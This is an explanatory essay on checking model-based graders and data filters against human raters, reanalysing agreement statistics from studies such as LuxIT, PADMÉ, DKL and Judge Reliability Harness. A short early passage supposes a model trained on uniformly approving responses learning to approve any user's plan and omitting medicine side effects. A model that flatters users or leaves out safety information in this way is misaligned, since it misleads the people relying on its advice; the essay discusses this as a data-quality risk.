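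People's judgments may still have some value. In the main comparison, AskLLM's model scored 28.6, slightly above the 27.5 for pages that had passed only basic filters, although Li and colleagues note that they couldn't fully explore how much results vary between runs. But the pages people consider good are not always the best training material. In another test with larger models, a fastText filter trained to recognise Wikipedia articles scored 35.7, compared with 41.0 for one trained on instructions and simple explanations from Reddit. Most readers would probably rate a Wikipedia article above a Reddit post, but the posts are more like the test questions.

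The same might not hold for instruction tuning, where a model sees far fewer examples and learns to imitate each output. A person who spots a wrong answer may therefore help more than one who spots a badly written web page. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with graded instruction examples and train a model on each filter's selection.

### What a single example cannot show

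Limits on similar examples, like DEITA's, stop a filter from keeping many highly graded near-copies. They don't help when a model learns a habit from the whole dataset that no single example reveals. For example, a response that approves of a user's sensible plan needs no correction, but if every user in the dataset has a sensible plan, the model may learn to approve of any plan. A limit on similar examples might remove none of these responses, because the plans could all be about different subjects.

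A safety screen that checks examples one at a time has the same limit. If one answer about a medicine leaves out the side effects, it may seem merely brief, but thousands of such answers could teach a model never to mention them.

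## Checking model graders against people, 2025 and 2026

Researchers who use a model to grade a whole dataset now often have people grade a sample of it too, typically about 100 examples. How well this checks the model's grades depends on which examples the people see, what information they have, and whether they agree with one another.

### One model and three native speakers

In *LuxIT*, Valline, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) made training data for Luxembourgish, which has about 600,000 speakers. They gave the language model DeepSeek-R1-0528 about 83,000 articles from Wikipedia and the news site RTL, from which it wrote 245,624 examples. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, then graded every example as 1 (poor), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (excellent) on linguistic quality, factual accuracy, instruction adherence and helpfulness. They removed any example that scored 1 on any of the four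 criteria.

GPT-5-mini kept 227,507 examples, or 92.6%. Three native speakers independently graded a random 100 examples from before the filtering on the same scale. A majority vote decided each grade, and only 69 of the 100 were kept. Sampling error could put the true figure anywhere from 60% to 78%, so it can't explain the gap.

Valline and colleagues do not say how many of those 100 examples the model kept, but their averages and standard deviations give a good idea. With only three possible grades, an average m and a standard deviation s determine the share of 1s (p₁) and 3s (p₃):

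p₃ − p₁ = m − 2, and p₃ + p₁ = s² + (m − 2)².

People's helpfulness grades averaged 2.29 with a standard deviation of 0.88, so about 57% were 3s and 28% were 1s. The table gives approximate shares for all four criteria. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among the three people, and Cohen's kappa measures agreement between the model and people.

| | People: 1 / 2 / 3 | GPT-5-mini: 1 / 2 / 3 | κ among people | κ, model and people |
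|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | 7% / 62% / 31% | 3% / 75% / 22% | 0.243 | 0.121 |
| Factual accuracy | 1% / 14% / 85% | 9% / 42% / 49% | −0.019 | −0.058 |
| Instruction adherence | 0% / 7% / 93% | 2% / 16% / 82% | 0.102 | 0.224 |
| Helpfulness | 28% / 15% / 57% | 0% / 26% / 74% | 0.090 | 0.076 |

GPT-5-mini therefore rejected between about 9 and 14 of the 100 examples, depending on how often one example got several 1s. Even if people also rejected all of those, at least 17 other examples that people rejected would have stayed in the dataset.

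Valline and colleagues conclude that the model is lenient, which is true of its overall pass rate, but it was stricter than people about facts. In the full dataset, 65% of the examples the model rejected had a 1 for factual accuracy and only 1.4% had a 1 for helpfulness. Most of the people's rejections must have been for helpfulness, because they gave few 1s for anything else. The model and the people rejected different kinds of example, so making the model stricter on everything would not make it agree with them.

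### What the prevalence effect explains

The prevalence effect accounts for much of the low agreement among people on factual accuracy and instruction adherence. If each person's grades for factual accuracy were distributed roughly as in the table, two people would give the same grade about 74% of the time by chance, and a kappa of −0.019 means they agreed at about that rate. But there is no sign that they could agree on which answers contained mistakes.

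For helpfulness, by contrast, people used all three grades, so a skewed distribution can't explain their low agreement, which was about 48% when chance alone would give about 43%. The definition probably explains at least part of it. A 3 requires "a genuinely useful, interesting, or creative instruction" and a comprehensive response, so it combines several qualities, some of them matters of taste. Some instructions about a local news story may also have seemed pointless to people who had not read the article.

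The prevalence effect also doesn't explain the negative kappa between people and the model on factual accuracy, where raw agreement was only 45%. One likely reason is that they were doing different tasks. The scale defines factual accuracy in terms of the source text and general knowledge. The researchers told the people to use only the information in the example, but the model had no such restriction and could mark down a claim that contradicted general knowledge. Neither saw the source article unless the instruction included it, so both could easily miss a fluent but false answer about, for example, a council meeting.

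Many of the disagreements would not have affected the filter. People and the model gave different grades for factual accuracy on 55 examples. There were so few 1s that in most of them one grade must have been a 2 and the other a 3, and both grades pass. The most useful statistic would be the kappa for the decision to keep or reject an example, which Valline and colleagues do not report. It could be at most 0.53, the value if people rejected everything the model rejected.

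### What a majority vote is worth

The 69% figure depends on majority votes among people who agreed little beyond chance. Suppose that 10% of examples are bad, and that each of three people is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. Kappa between any two of them is 0.11, close to the figures for helpfulness and instruction adherence. Their majority vote is right 84% of the time, but it rejects 22.5% of the examples, more than twice the share that are bad, and nearly two thirds of the rejected examples are good. The 31 rejections in the LuxIT sample could also include many good examples. Or they could reflect stable differences in taste, in which case the majority vote would reflect the most common taste among the three people.

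Majority voting can also make a dataset look better than the individual grades do. Valline and colleagues note that the majority gave a 3 for factual accuracy to 94.2% of the examples that people kept, and take this as a sign of generally high quality. But if three people each gave a 3 to a random 85% of examples without reading them, the majority would still give a 3 to about 94%, so the figure is weak evidence that the answers are accurate.

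Training on LuxIT still raised scores on Luxembourgish language exams for 12 of 14 small models, with an average gain of 5.4 percentage points across all 14. But the study does not include models trained on the unfiltered data or on a random selection, so the exam scores don't show whether the filter improved the dataset.

### Studies with higher agreement

Four studies from 2026 report better figures, though for different tasks and comparisons:

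- Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, made pairs of customer-service transcripts for testing model graders. In each pair, they instructed an agent to behave better in one transcript than in the other, and the label records which one was meant to be better. Two models then compared the transcripts, and a pair survived only if both models agreed with the label.
- Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLLM*, turned social media posts, blogs and reviews into examples that train models to imitate individual people. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, graded them.
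- Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, used the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct to judge whether synthetic examples of an assistant recommending tourist attractions fulfilled the user's request.
- Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, had Llama 3.1 70B rate test questions and answers about technical manuals from 1 to 10, and kept only those with a 10.

| | Sample | Human graders | Result | What the result compares |
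|---|---|---|---|---|
| PADMÉ | 150 pairs, before filtering | Six, in two panels of three | Label accuracy rose from 73.3% to 84.6%, and α from 0.468 to 0.694 | Labels with the people's majority |
| HumanLLM | 120 training examples, after filtering | Three, with two per example | α = 0.65; average grade 4.65 out of 5 | People with one another |
| SynAE | 100 synthetic examples | Number not stated | κ = 0.61; F1 = 0.86 | Model with people |
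| DKL | 100 test questions | Three experts | The filter removed about 71% of the 24 that experts called ill-formed | Filter with people |

These figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. HumanLLM's alpha of 0.65 shows that people agreed fairly well about invented details and plausibility, but it doesn't measure whether Qwen agreed with them. PADMÉ's alpha of 0.694 measures how well the labels matched the majority, while alpha among the people was only 0.350 before filtering and 0.383 after. The rise in PADMÉ's alpha against the majority isn't separate evidence from the rise in accuracy. The better transcript was about equally likely to appear first or second, so chance agreement was close to 50% and alpha was roughly 2 × accuracy − 1.

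SynAE's F1 score combines the share of the model's passes that were correct with the share of valid examples that it passed. It doesn't count the invalid examples that the model correctly failed, so it can be high even when the model passes many invalid ones. If Mistral and the human graders passed the same share of examples, an F1 of 0.86 and a kappa of 0.61 would mean that about 64% were valid and that Mistral passed a quarter of the invalid ones. A grader that passed all of these examples would still have an F1 of 0.78, but its kappa would be 0.

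The DKL result is based on 24 ill-formed questions, 17 of which the filter removed. With so few questions, the filter's true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%.

### Good examples among the rejects

A check of the examples that a filter keeps can show how many bad ones got through, but not how many good ones the filter threw away. PADMÉ is the only one of the four studies that reports how people judged both groups:

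| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agreed with the label | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| People disagreed with the label | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 104 | 46 | 150 |

The filter removed 60% of the pairs whose label people disputed, but also 20% of those whose label they accepted. People had accepted the label on nearly half of the pairs it removed. The second model contributed little, since people agreed with the label on eight of the ten additional pairs it removed. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but Chang and colleagues could notice the problem only because people also saw the removed pairs. Some of the 22 apparent mistakes may be human errors, since a panel of three was unanimous on only about half of the pairs.

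In *HumanLLM*, the filter removed about 1.2 million of 2.1 million scenarios and 1.4 million of 2.7 million question-and-answer pairs. Lei and colleagues describe no check of the discarded material, and the average of 4.65 out of 5 does not show whether the discarded examples were good or bad.

Bhushan and colleagues also don't report how many sound questions their filter rejected, but we can estimate it roughly. The filter removed 26% of the questions about one manual and 32% of those about the other. If it removed the same shares of the 50 questions that experts checked for each manual, it rejected about 29 in all. Seventeen of these were ill-formed, so it also rejected about 12 of the 76 sound questions. The strict threshold of 10 out of 10 may explain these wrongful rejections.

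When a filter rejects few examples, a simple random sample contains too few rejected ones to be informative. A random 200 from LuxIT's original data would include about 15 that GPT-5-mini rejected. It is better to check 100 kept examples and 100 rejected ones, then weight the results by the size of each group. If people found 20 faulty examples among the kept hundred and 40 among the rejected hundred, the full dataset would have about 45,500 faulty examples among those kept and 7,200 among those rejected. The filter would have caught only 14% of the faulty examples and removed about 10,900 good ones. Checking only kept examples would have shown that 80% of them were sound, but not that the filter had hardly improved the dataset.

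### Using other models as the check

Some researchers check a dataset with other models. In *WildSci*, Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 multiple-choice science questions from articles in *Nature Communications*. Models from the Qwen family wrote the questions and answers. An ensemble that included a Mistral model then gave eight responses per question in total, with an extra option for "none of the above" or unanswerable. Liu and colleagues discarded a question if most of its responses were that option, and sorted the remaining questions by how many responses matched the original answer.

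This test is more informative than asking a model whether a question looks good. The model that wrote the question had the article, but the models answering it had only the question and the options. If they still reach the original answer, the question is probably clear and the answer is more likely to be right. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the question may be hard or the original answer may be wrong when most of the models choose a different one, but the vote can't show which.

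Eight responses also provide much less evidence than eight independent experts would, because each model answered four times and would probably repeat its misunderstandings. The ensemble drew on the same family of models that wrote the questions. If a common misconception leads a Qwen model to write a wrong answer, other models that learned it from similar text may confirm the answer, and the question will end up in the group with full agreement. Two of the authors read 200 of the questions, but they did this to classify the kinds of reasoning involved rather than to check the answers.

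Valline and colleagues ran a small pilot in which both GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5 graded examples, and the shares that the two models kept differed by a few percent. The stronger model may still have corrected some of the weaker one's mistakes, because similar shares don't show that the two models kept the same examples. Two graders can each reject 7% of a dataset without rejecting any of the same examples. The two models also come from the same company, so they may misjudge what Luxembourgish readers find useful in the same way. The pilot is a reasonable argument for using the cheaper model, but weak evidence that either model grades correctly.

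### Stress tests

Researchers can also test a grader by changing an example in a way that should have a known effect on its grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the research organisation RAND that does this automatically. One test rewrites a response so that it clearly deserves the opposite verdict, and the grader should change its grade. Others alter the spacing, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content, and the grade should stay the same. The software also submits identical responses twice to check whether the grader is consistent.

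Dev and colleagues tested four model graders on four sets of material, and none was reliable on all four. The graders were fairly reliable on two sets with yes-or-no verdicts about harmful content. They did worse on student essays graded from 1 to 6, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected grade to only 40% of paraphrased essays. Some of this drop is to be expected with six possible grades instead of two. The graders' errors on the essays were usually small, averaging between 0.23 and 0.48 of a grade.

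Changes in layout caused more problems than changes in wording on the essays and on one of the two harmful-content sets. An ordinary human check would probably miss this weakness, because people see each example in only one layout. A filter with the same weakness could discard good examples because of stray spaces or blank lines.

The fourth set consisted of AI agent transcripts that the software had edited to either violate or meet the criteria. Three graders each caught 14 of 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Claude did better on the transcripts edited to meet the criteria, accepting 15 of 16, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 12. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish missed violations from false ones. The results can't reliably rank the graders, because each test used only 16 transcripts and each of the other sets had only ten original items.

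Stress tests also need human checks. When a model edited the transcripts, people had to correct 14 of the 16 that were supposed to contain violations, partly because the model's safety training interfered. Stress tests also cover only the faults that someone thought to insert. For LuxIT, changing one date or name in each of 100 answers would show whether GPT-5-mini detects factual errors, but it would not have revealed the disagreement about helpfulness.

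### When to rely on people

People are the obvious choice for judging how people react to a text. Native speakers know whether a Luxembourgish sentence sounds natural, and LuxIT's three graders agreed best on linguistic quality. GPT-5-mini answered only 55% of questions correctly on the most advanced level of the Luxembourgish exams. People also notice problems that nobody has listed in advance. Bhushan and colleagues built their filter after reading some of the test questions and finding them incomplete or impossible to understand out of context.

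The case for model graders is strongest when the material is long, technical or outside what human graders know. PADMÉ's telecom transcripts had a median of 48 messages, and judging them required knowledge of a company policy more than 3,700 words long. Across all the material, two people on the same panel agreed on only 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5, which graded each transcript separately, put 85% of the 1,000 filtered pairs in the same order as the labels. The two percentages come from different sets of pairs, and the filter had removed pairs where two other models disagreed with the label. Even so, the strongest models probably now detect these differences more consistently than the available people.

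*DKL* provides a closer comparison, because Llama 3.3 70B and the experts both had a reference answer. When a model answered without consulting documents, Llama's judgments matched the experts' majority on 84% of well-formed questions. The experts agreed with one another 78% of the time, though that figure also covers ill-formed questions. When the model had relevant passages in front of it, Llama matched the majority 97% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 95% of the time. These results don't clearly show that a fourth expert would have graded better than Llama.

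A model grader can be right when it disagrees with people. In LuxIT, GPT-5-mini gave a 1 for factual accuracy to about nine of the 100 examples, while the human graders gave almost no 1s. The model may have caught errors that the people missed, or it may have invented them. Someone with the original articles could probably settle these cases in an afternoon. That would show more about how well the model judges factual accuracy than having three more people grade the same 100 examples without the articles.

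### What an informative check should report

Readers need to know how the researchers drew the sample, and how many of its examples the filter had kept and how many it had rejected. They also need to know who the graders were, whether they worked independently, and whether they had the same information as the model. Chang and colleagues' study is a good example because the people and the filtering models saw the same transcripts, policy and criterion, with no indication of which transcript was meant to be better.

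The most useful result is the table of paired decisions at the threshold that the filter actually uses. Bhushan and colleagues print such a table for the model that judged answers written without documents:

| | Model: correct | Model: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: correct | 25 | 8 |
| Experts: incorrect | 4 | 39 |

These four numbers show that the model wrongly failed 8 of 33 correct answers and wrongly passed 4 of 43 incorrect ones, for a kappa of 0.67. A reader could not recover the four numbers from kappa alone. Evaluating a filter requires the same table with confidence intervals, plus weights if the sample contains extra rejected examples.

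Researchers should calculate agreement among the human graders from grades given before any discussion, and report it separately for each criterion, along with the share of each grade. If agreement is low, a majority vote is a poor standard for judging the model, and it would be better to publish the individual grades and check the disputed facts against a source. Where serious faults are rare, a random sample of 100 examples may contain only two or three, so researchers should also report how many known faults they inserted and how many the model grader caught.
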